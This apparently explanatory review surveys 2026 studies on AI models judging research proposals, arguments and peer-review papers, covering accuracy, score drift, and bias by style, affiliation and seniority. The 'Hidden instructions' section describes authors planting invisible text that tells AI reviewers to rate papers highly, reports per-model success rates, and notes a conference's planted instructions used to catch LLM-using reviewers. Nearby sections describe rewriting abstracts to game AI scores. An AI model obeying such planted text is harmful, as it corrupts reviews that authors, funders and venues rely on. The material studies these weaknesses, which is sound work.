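A good proposal on a neglected topic would fail this standard because it would match no published paper. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that matched no published paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. The study did not cover alignment, and several of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

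Newer models do much better when the problem is fixed and they can learn from experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI development tasks. The model or expert chose which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

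Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but their benchmark does not test it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) looked at how well models choose questions and design studies in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

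*IdeaTaste* seems to conflict with *TasteVal*, because its models were better at finding problems than methods. The likely reason is that its models had to commit to a method on paper, while those in *TasteVal* could run an experiment, see the result and try something else. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested, which beat experienced researchers at fixing known alignment failures, also had this kind of feedback, but a model ranking grant proposals does not.

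### Judging arguments

Models are much better at judging arguments than at judging proposals. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measured how well models reason about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle, including many about how to align and govern AI. The index combines three benchmarks:

- LMCA (60% of the score) compares models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on topics such as philosophy and AI risk.
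- ACCoRD (20%) checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should not think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.
- DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many about situations where a model interacts with copies of itself.

A score of 0 means guessing. Perfect reasoning would not quite earn 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The team estimates that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA, which makes the ceiling for the index

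0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, and the leading models' scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

In LMCA, experts rate the strength of critiques, so they don't have to agree on who is right about the disputed question. Nobody can prove whether utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, but its supporters and opponents can often agree that a particular objection is strong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what she believes.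 Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise endorses her moral beliefs by calling all her beliefs true.

The experts agreed with each other far more than the TASTE researchers did. In a test on 52 critiques, their first ratings were closer to the group's final average than GPT-5's, the best model at the time. After seven to eight hours of discussion, only three large disagreements remained. They agreed closely even on the strength of a critique whose conclusion some of them rejected. However, the experts were a small group who worked together on the project, and one of them, Emery Cooper, has rated almost the whole dataset.

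The same model can therefore lead the index and score 51% on TASTE. The index and TASTE use different scales, but if TASTE scores are converted so that guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, 51% becomes 2, the 62% that Opus 5 reached when giving its own judgement becomes only 24, and the researchers' 77% becomes 54.

Part of the difference may be noise in a small benchmark, but the tasks also differ. Almost everything needed to judge a critique is in the text, while the value of a proposal also depends on results that do not exist yet and on what else the field needs. A proposal can contain no bad arguments and still not be worth funding. A high score on the index is therefore a better reason to trust a model's criticism of a proposal's reasoning than to trust its ranking of proposals.

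### Training a better judge

Some mistakes models make when judging arguments are easy to train away. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports the results of training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on a few hundred expert ratings from LMCA. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the worthless critiques (those the expert had rated 0.1 or lower) written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

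The gap between 29% and 10% may partly reflect how Cooper and colleagues selected critiques for LMCA, so it does not prove that a machine-like style misled the model. They used LLM judges to pick which model-written critiques to include, looking for ones on which the best judges disagreed and some that those judges rated highly, sometimes wrongly. The worthless model-written critiques were therefore more likely to be ones that an LLM judge would overrate. Real applicants could produce the same effect without meaning to cheat, by asking a model for ten drafts and submitting the one that another model rates highest.

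Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised their wording. The improvement was less reliable on Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original in two of five trials. In one of the other three, the researchers trained the model for longer, and it did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. They warn that another model trained to write arguments that this judge rates highly would probably learn to exploit the judge's remaining weaknesses.

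Training a judge of research proposals the same way would be harder, because the experts' answers conflict much more often. Baig and colleagues tried the simpler method of showing models examples of the researchers' scores and comments before the test. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 dropped from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest they were learning which techniques each researcher liked rather than what makes a proposal good.

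## How accurate are AI peer reviews?

A peer reviewer has to judge a paper's arguments, which current models do fairly well, and also decide how good the paper is overall, which they find much harder. Researchers have compared AI and human reviews of thousands of papers, mostly from machine-learning conferences. They have used four different tests of accuracy:

- whether a review finds real errors in the paper
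- whether its score matches the scores that human reviewers give
- whether its score predicts the decision to accept or reject the paper
- whether authors and editors find it useful

A reviewer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a paper has a mistake in an appendix that makes its conclusion false, all three human reviewers miss it, and the conference accepts the paper with an average score of 7 out of 10. An AI reviewer that finds the mistake and gives the paper a 2 will look wrong about both the score and the decision. Another might miss the mistake, give the paper a 7 because well-written papers on popular topics usually get one, and add two pages of good advice about the charts. That reviewer would match the human scores, predict the decision and please the authors.

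Reviewers who find the same problem can also disagree about how much it matters. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had four leading models review a paper that won an award at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. All four pointed out the same mismatch between the abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a four-point scale.

### Finding errors

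Human reviewers often miss flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested the AI review system they had built for AAAI-26, another large AI conference. The system checks a paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticises and revises its own draft. For the test, they had a language model create 783 versions of published papers, each with one inserted error. The system caught 64% of the errors, while a model given a single request caught 43%.

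| Type of inserted error | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| How the paper sets out its problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation methods | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance and relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |

The system did worst on significance errors. The stage that checks for them caught 53%, but some of the errors it caught never reached the final review.

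No people reviewed the altered papers, so the share of these errors that human reviewers would catch is unknown. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test built with 1,164 model-written contradictions. People who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences.

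A catch rate also ignores false alarms, which waste researchers' time and can get a good paper rejected. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. This limit may have helped the AI reviewers by restricting them to their best points.

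About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer mentioned. However, pairs of AI reviews overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviews. A conference that replaced three people with three models would therefore get a narrower set of criticisms, even if each review were better.

### Matching scores and predicting decisions

Human reviewers agree so little about scores that matching them is a low standard for an AI. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others' ratings. On a sample of 99 papers, the correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a single human reviewer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so Opus 5.5 may be no better than a person at this but is unlikely to be much worse.

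Earlier AI reviews did less well. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report that AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with each other. They also found that human scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026 better than AI scores did, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.71. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

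That comparison probably overstates the human advantage. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews removes more random error. The AI scores came from official reviews that a detector had classed as AI-generated, so both human and AI scores helped determine the decisions they were used to predict. *PaperScorer* (2026) avoids this problem for AI scores by testing models that played no part in the decisions. GPT-5.5 had an AUC of 0.69 on ICLR papers, and a model trained for the task reached 0.76. The trained model's scores also tracked later citations about as well as human scores did, though the correlation was only about 0.25.

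Acceptance decisions are partly luck. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues note. A model that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would therefore reproduce the effects of luck as well as the committee's good judgement.

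Predicting acceptance is also weak evidence that a model can recognise the best work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. A third were rejected, a third were accepted as posters and a third were chosen for talks, which are much rarer. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none scored the talks significantly higher than the posters. Human reviewers' scores did distinguish talks from posters, although the organisers had those scores when they chose the talks. The models' limitation matters to a funder that can support only a few projects.

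Another weakness of tests on old papers is that a model may have learned the decisions in training. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers with known decisions, and it named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. An older version, Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognised, when about five acceptances would be expected at its usual rates. Guo has therefore registered tests against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

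### An AI review for every paper

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to give every paper an official AI review. Biswas and colleagues produced 22,977 of them in less than a day, for under $1 each. Each review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation. The conference used the AI reviews alongside at least two human reviews per paper and did not replace any human reviewers.

In a voluntary survey, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three: dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

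About half of the responding reviewers and committee members thought the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved decisions.

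Ratings of usefulness may partly reflect length. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that had been padded without adding useful information. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. GPT-5 covered more of the weaknesses that people had raised than another human reviewer did, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms.

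### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 tested two policies for how human reviewers could use LLMs. One banned LLMs completely. The other, permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

Kim, Deng and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban, which scored an average of 3.31 out of 6, and 26.5% of the others, which averaged 3.32. The researchers also randomly assigned reviewers to a policy and compared the two groups' scores on 940 papers that both had reviewed. The averages differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

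These results estimate the effect of a policy, and many reviewers ignored the policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. If a policy affects scores only by changing how many people use LLMs, then

effect of policy = difference in LLM use × effect of LLM use

Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. Dividing the top of the confidence interval, 0.071, by 0.69 gives about 0.10, so if those reports are accurate, LLM use is unlikely to raise a score by more than a tenth of a point. But a detector of AI-written text found a much smaller gap between the randomly assigned groups, classing 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the true difference in use was only 13 percentage points, the same interval allows an effect of more than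 half a point on the six-point scale.

Neither estimate of LLM use is very reliable. Detectors make mistakes, and the survey left out reviewers whom ICML had caught breaking the rules. ICML caught them by hiding instructions in the papers that made an LLM include telltale phrases in its output. This method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who later admitted using an LLM.

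The experiment also provides little evidence on letting a model choose the score, because even the permissive policy allowed only help with reading and writing, although 36.5% of reviewers under it admitted a forbidden use. An average effect near zero could also result from errors in both directions, if LLM use raised some papers' scores and lowered others'.

When a study does not assign AI-use policies at random, differences between reviewers may explain its results. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), when an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review gave the same ICLR 2024 paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. AI assistance may have raised the scores, but generous reviewers may also have been more likely to use AI.

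### The best result for AI reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It uses 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that gives academics feedback on drafts before journal submission. rapidPeer chooses its expert reviewers carefully and pays them well. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

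Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, then with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the AI reviews with the human ones. It listed the important topics for each paper before seeing any reviews, so that it could not pick topics to suit one side. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the reviews without knowing which were written by humans.

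The AI reviews scored much better than the human reviews on every measure. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge might rate AI writing higher for its style alone, King and Worthington also ran a test with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The editors' verdicts are an important further check because they don't depend on an AI judge.

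This is strong evidence that a current model can give authors better feedback than well-paid experts, but much weaker evidence that a model should decide which papers get attention. The service tells reviewers to be comprehensive and not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so the study compared advice and did not test verdicts on papers. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice improved the papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewers.

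Two journal comparisons of AI and human reviews had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI, and rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because an AI review can be better than a typical human one while a set of AI reviews raises a narrower range of points than a set of human reviews.

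### Scores that depend on the model

AI reviewers' scores are much less reliable than their advice. Many models score papers too high. Fichtl and colleagues found that people gave 50 ICLR 2026 submissions an average of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave them 6.8 and two open models gave them 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers similarly to the human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.60 with their average scores, but the open models' scores had almost no relation to the human ones. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), different AI reviewers' average ratings of the same 150 papers ranged from 3.95 to 8.43.

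Newer models can be too harsh instead. Guo gave 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions to two versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 62% of them worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 10% worth accepting. Opus 5.5 accepted no paper that Opus 4.6 had rejected. Two versions of Gemini showed almost the same drop. Telling the Claude models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not close the gap.

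Opus 5.5 gave harsher verdicts than Opus 4.6, partly because it seems to have found about twice as many real weaknesses. When Guo rewrote the reviews in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was also closer to that of human reviewers. On a separate sample of 57 papers, 30% of human reviews favoured acceptance, compared with 14% for Opus 5.5 and 58% for Opus 4.6.

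A funder could reduce the problem by taking each version's top 30% instead of using a fixed pass mark. The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on one sample. Even so, updating the model would have replaced about 5 of the 17 papers in the top 30%.

Scores also change when the same model reviews the same paper again. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. The scores stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers, and human reviewers often disagree by more than that, though Voss treats the variation as a basic failure. It matters mainly for papers near a cut-off, and averaging the scores from several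 reviews would reduce it.

A model can grade consistently without grading accurately, for example by rejecting everything. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had models grade attempts to solve open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave the same grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra never let a submission past the second grading hurdle, so its verdicts beyond that point were perfectly consistent.

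The faults authors hear about also depend on whether the reviewer is a person or an LLM, and on which LLM it is. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that LLM reviews more often mentioned missing comparisons with other methods, while human reviews more often mentioned computational cost. In Guo's study, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards questioned novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, while GPT and Gemini models did so in at most 21%. If a field relied on one of these models, authors would learn to prepare for the objections it raises most often.

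### Research on global priorities

The closest comparison to alignment research comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers on global priorities and publishes the results. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared The Unjournal's human evaluations with GPT-5 Pro's on 45 economics and social science papers. The project's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also support AI safety research.

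GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating. Averaging inflates this figure by removing some of the noise in human ratings. After correcting for that, Klotzbücher and colleagues estimated the model's agreement with a single evaluator at 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between two human evaluators. With so few papers, the true figures could be quite different.

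GPT-5 Pro did less well on a measure that also accounts for the distance between ratings. On this measure, the correlation was 0.57 between pairs of human evaluators but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average. One likely reason is that the model gave more moderate ratings than people did to papers they thought were excellent or terrible. This would matter little for average papers, but funders are usually looking for the few excellent ones.

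The human evaluators agreed with each other much less on some questions than on others. Their rank correlation was 0.36 for a paper's methods, 0.18 for how far it advanced knowledge and 0.13 for its global relevance. The last two are closest to what a funder needs to know, so even a model that matched a typical evaluator would be a weak guide to them. GPT-5 Pro's written criticisms covered nearly all of the human experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others.

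### Would this carry over to conceptual alignment work?

Most conference papers report experiments or proofs, while conceptual alignment papers rely mainly on argument. ICML had a separate track for 743 position papers, which argue for a view about the field, but it banned all of their reviewers from using LLMs and left the papers out of the experiment.

AI reviewers' skill at finding errors is the most likely to carry over to conceptual alignment research. Models rate the strength of philosophical arguments well, and the AAAI-26 system caught two-thirds of the errors in how papers set out their problems. But AI reviewers would lose some of their advantages. Running code rarely helps with a conceptual argument, and there may be no other method to compare it with. Fichtl and colleagues found that AI reviewers suggest extra experiments or analyses more often than people do, which would be little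 help when no experiment can settle the question.

AI review scores are less likely to carry over to alignment research. AI reviewers are weakest at judging novelty and significance, and models did poorly on the TASTE benchmark at predicting which safety proposals researchers preferred. Acceptance decisions are little help in checking the scores, because much conceptual work appears on forums that don't accept or reject papers. Votes on a forum post partly measure whether readers already agreed with it.

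The human baseline can also differ between venues. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 covered 52% of human criticisms at ICLR but 33% at *Nature Communications*, while another human reviewer covered 27% and 14%. Overlap between human reviewers fell proportionally more, so GPT-5's drop alone doesn't show that it was worse at reviewing natural science.

A direct test could use 60 unpublished conceptual papers, so that no model could have been trained on readers' responses to them. The authors would insert three flaws in each, such as a key term that changes meaning halfway through or a conclusion that needs an unstated assumption. Experts with different views about alignment would review the altered papers, and so would several models. If catches were independent, 180 flaws would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between reviewers who catch 45% of them and those who catch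 60%.

Other experts would then rate every criticism for correctness and importance without knowing who wrote it, as in the study of *Nature*-family papers. Reviewers would then also get credit for finding real errors that nobody had inserted. Both groups would also score the original versions, with the models doing so several times and again after each major update. A year later, the researchers could ask authors which criticisms had made them change or abandon a conclusion. Authors sometimes reject correct criticism, so someone with no stake in the paper would need to check their answers.

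## Can authors and writing style sway AI reviewers?

If a funder scores proposals with Claude, an applicant can keep revising a draft and asking Claude to score it until the deadline. Authors can't practise on a journal's human reviewers this way, because nobody tells them who the reviewers will be.

Applicants can benefit from an AI reviewer's biases without intending to cheat. Suppose someone writes several versions of a proposal, asks a model which is best and submits that one. Some of that version's lead over the others may be real merit, and some is random error, which disappears when the funder's model scores the proposal afresh. But the model may also have a consistent bias, such as scoring proposals with long introductions higher. The applicant then keeps that part of the lead without knowing where it came from, and other applicants copy the winning proposals.

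Authors gain little by learning a human reviewer's quirks, because each reviewer sees only a few papers, but a model's quirks become worth learning when it scores most of a field's papers. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

### Rewriting only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested how much an author could gain by changing only the abstract. They used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, half human research and half AI-generated. In most runs, a language model wrote four new abstracts for a paper, an AI reviewer scored the paper six times with each one, and the best abstract became the starting point for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers compared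 eight reviews of the revised paper with eight of the original.

One study tested three kinds of rewriting: paraphrasing without changing the meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims. For about 38% of papers, at least one of these raised the rating by a statistically significant amount. In the successful cases, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 points with GPT-5.4 Mini. Each attempt took about five minutes and cost about $1.

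The typical gain was smaller than those figures, which leave out the failures. If 38% of papers gained 1.31 points and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.5 points. Some successes were probably luck. With three tries per paper and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, up to about 14% of papers (1 − 0.95³) would show a significant rise even if rewriting had no effect. Chance would therefore explain less than half of the 38%.

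Rewriting worked best on papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of those attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 30% for borderline papers. Part of this difference may have come from papers that first scored low by chance and would have scored higher on a second reading even without rewriting.

Better presentation doesn't explain the gains well. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though the experiments stayed the same and the abstract made up only about 3.5% of the text. Abstracts written to raise one model's scores also raised scores from other models, though less often, so an author would not need to know which model a funder uses. The method was less effective on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, succeeding for 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT.

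### Revising a whole paper to satisfy an AI review

Authors usually revise more than the abstract. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent read the AI reviews of a paper and rewrote its presentation over several rounds, without changing the experiments, figures or results. Across more than 500 recent preprints and three reviewer models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. In one case, the reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets but counted the choice of the same datasets as a strength after the rewrite, and the score rose from 3 to 6.

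The study also included an agent that revised papers without being told to game the reviewer. Its revisions raised scores by 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than half the gain from deliberate gaming on the same papers. An honest author who keeps revising until the AI reviewer gives a high score might therefore get much of the same advantage.

Presentation could raise the scores of papers with obvious gaps in their experiments only to around 5.0 to 5.5. Attempts to answer the reviewer's criticisms were also unreliable, and the criticisms became more severe in about 32% of rounds.

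Simpler methods had smaller effects. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 papers once each, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, and the papers became more alike. Hatzel and colleagues revised 984 papers ten times each in response to AI reviews, and they also measured how much scores changed when nobody edited the paper:

| | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
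|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited papers, reviewed again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Any edits, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% would have risen without them. The effect was statistically clear but small. One likely reason is that the editing model kept its changes whether or not they raised the score, while the agents behind the two larger effects above kept only versions that scored better.

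Letting the editing model invent evidence did not help any further. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the changes may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safeguards kept it from inventing much.

A higher score after revision can be deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper better. Hatzel and colleagues call for human reviewers to read both the original and revised versions, which would show how much of the increase they think is deserved.

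### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried to cheat by adding text to their papers that is hidden from human readers and tells an AI reviewer to be positive. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models with 898 conference papers, looking at papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

The effect of the hidden instruction depended heavily on the model. For papers from ICLR 2025, it raised 74.3% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores and 7.3% of GPT-5.4's. It lifted 62.6% of the papers to 8 or above with Gemini and 0.4% with GPT-5.4. Gemini's percentages are less certain because it had scored only about 40 of these papers below 8. The effect also varied between sets of papers, with GPT-4o Mini raising its score for 26% of the ICLR 2025 papers and 96% of those from NeurIPS 2022.

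Hidden instructions are easier to forbid than rewritten abstracts. ICLR 2026 classes hidden instructions as research misconduct, and an organiser who finds one has clear evidence of what the author intended. A rewritten abstract looks like ordinary editing and doesn't break that rule.

### Confident and cautious writing

Authors who never consult an AI reviewer can still gain or lose from their normal writing style. In *Style over Substance?*, an October study, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers from ICLR 2026 in different styles, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. One pair of versions differed in how confident the writing sounded. In another pair, one version imitated experienced researchers who were native English speakers, and the other imitated experienced researchers who were non-native speakers. Six models then reviewed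 each version separately.

All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. These are the results for three of them:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

With Sonnet 4.6, 21.0% of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% passed only in their cautious version.

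The models mostly penalised caution rather than rewarding confidence. Sonnet 4.6 gave the original papers an average of 4.68, the confident versions 4.58 and the cautious versions 4.17. In a follow-up test, adding hedges such as "may" and "suggests" to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models. Adding emphatic words to the cautious versions lowered their scores further.

All six models gave the confident version higher marks than the cautious one even for evidence and soundness, although the evidence was the same in both. A reviewer could reasonably think that a hedged paper achieved less, since "this method may reduce lying" claims less than "this method reduces lying", but that doesn't justify a lower mark for the evidence. The cautious versions did score lowest on an automatic check of whether the rewriting had preserved the facts, partly because of the hedges themselves.

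The cautious versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so most real papers would probably lose less.

Non-native style had no significant effect on any model's overall ratings in the main test. The test could detect such a bias, because four of the six models clearly favoured the native versions when the researchers told them to give weight to style. However, the non-native versions were grammatical and ready to publish, so the result doesn't cover papers with frequent language errors.

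### How a model can match human scores and still be biased

Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest bias towards confident writing among the three models in the table, yet its scores for the original papers were closer to human scores than human reviewers' scores were to each other. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set aside one human reviewer of each paper, averaged the scores of the others, and calculated

closeness = 1 − |reviewer's score − average of the other human scores|

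after converting all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.882 and the human reviewers 0.835. On the original ten-point scale, Sonnet typically missed the human average by a little over one point, while a human reviewer missed it by about one and a half.

This measure favours reviewers who give moderate scores. Suppose the other reviewers' scores average 4 for half the papers and 6 for the rest. A model that gives every paper a 5 will always be off by one point, even though it can't tell the two groups apart. It will beat a human reviewer who is right on average but always two points too high or too low. Sonnet 4.6's scores did distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones to some extent, but their closeness to the other reviewers' scores would not have shown this on its own.

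A bias against a minority of papers also has little effect on the average. If one paper in ten were as cautious as the rewritten versions, and Sonnet marked each down by 0.4 points, its closeness to human reviewers would fall by less than 0.005. If those reviewers also disliked cautious writing, the bias could bring Sonnet closer to them. Comparing two versions of one paper reveals the bias because the research is the same in both, so any consistent difference in scores must come from the writing.

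### Affiliation, seniority and gender

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models, including GPT-4o Mini, on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, changing only the author's details. The models could see the author's name and university.

Most ratings did not change when the listed university did, but those that changed usually favoured the higher-ranked university. On papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the higher-ranked university higher in 25.2% of comparisons and lower in 7.4%. The figures for GPT-4o Mini were 15.3% and 6.2%. One Gemini review listed a University of Lagos affiliation as a minor concern because it might mean limited resources.

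Some ties hid a small preference. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a 6 and 40% to a 7, it will write 6, but its weighted average is 6.4. On accepted papers, the written ratings of Ministral 8B, a small model, tied in 94% of comparisons, but its weighted averages favored the higher-ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. Even a difference of a few hundredths of a point would count here, so these percentages show the direction of the bias but not its size.

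The 2025 preprint of *Justice in Judgment* estimated how much an author's university affects decisions. Adding a higher-ranked university to papers that had no author details changed 16.7% of Gemini's rejections to acceptances, compared with 10.3% for a lower-ranked one. The difference of about six percentage points is a better measure of bias than the 16.7%, since adding any university changed some decisions.

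Several models rated more than a quarter of accepted papers higher when the named author was a senior research leader instead of an undergraduate, and rarely rated them lower. Models also tended to rate papers higher when the author had 100 publications at leading venues rather than none. Gender had smaller and less consistent effects. GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women's names, while Gemini more often favoured men's.

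### Independent researchers in a small field

These experiments used machine-learning papers, so applying their results to alignment funding is an inference. But the biases could easily add up in a small field where a few company laboratories and fellowships are well known. An independent researcher may have no familiar affiliation, few formal publications and a proposal that began as a forum post, and forum writers on alignment often say how unsure they are. If an AI reviewer takes off a little for each of these, the same people are marked down several times.

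Hiding names would help, but less than in a large field. A proposal usually describes the applicant's earlier work, which may identify them.

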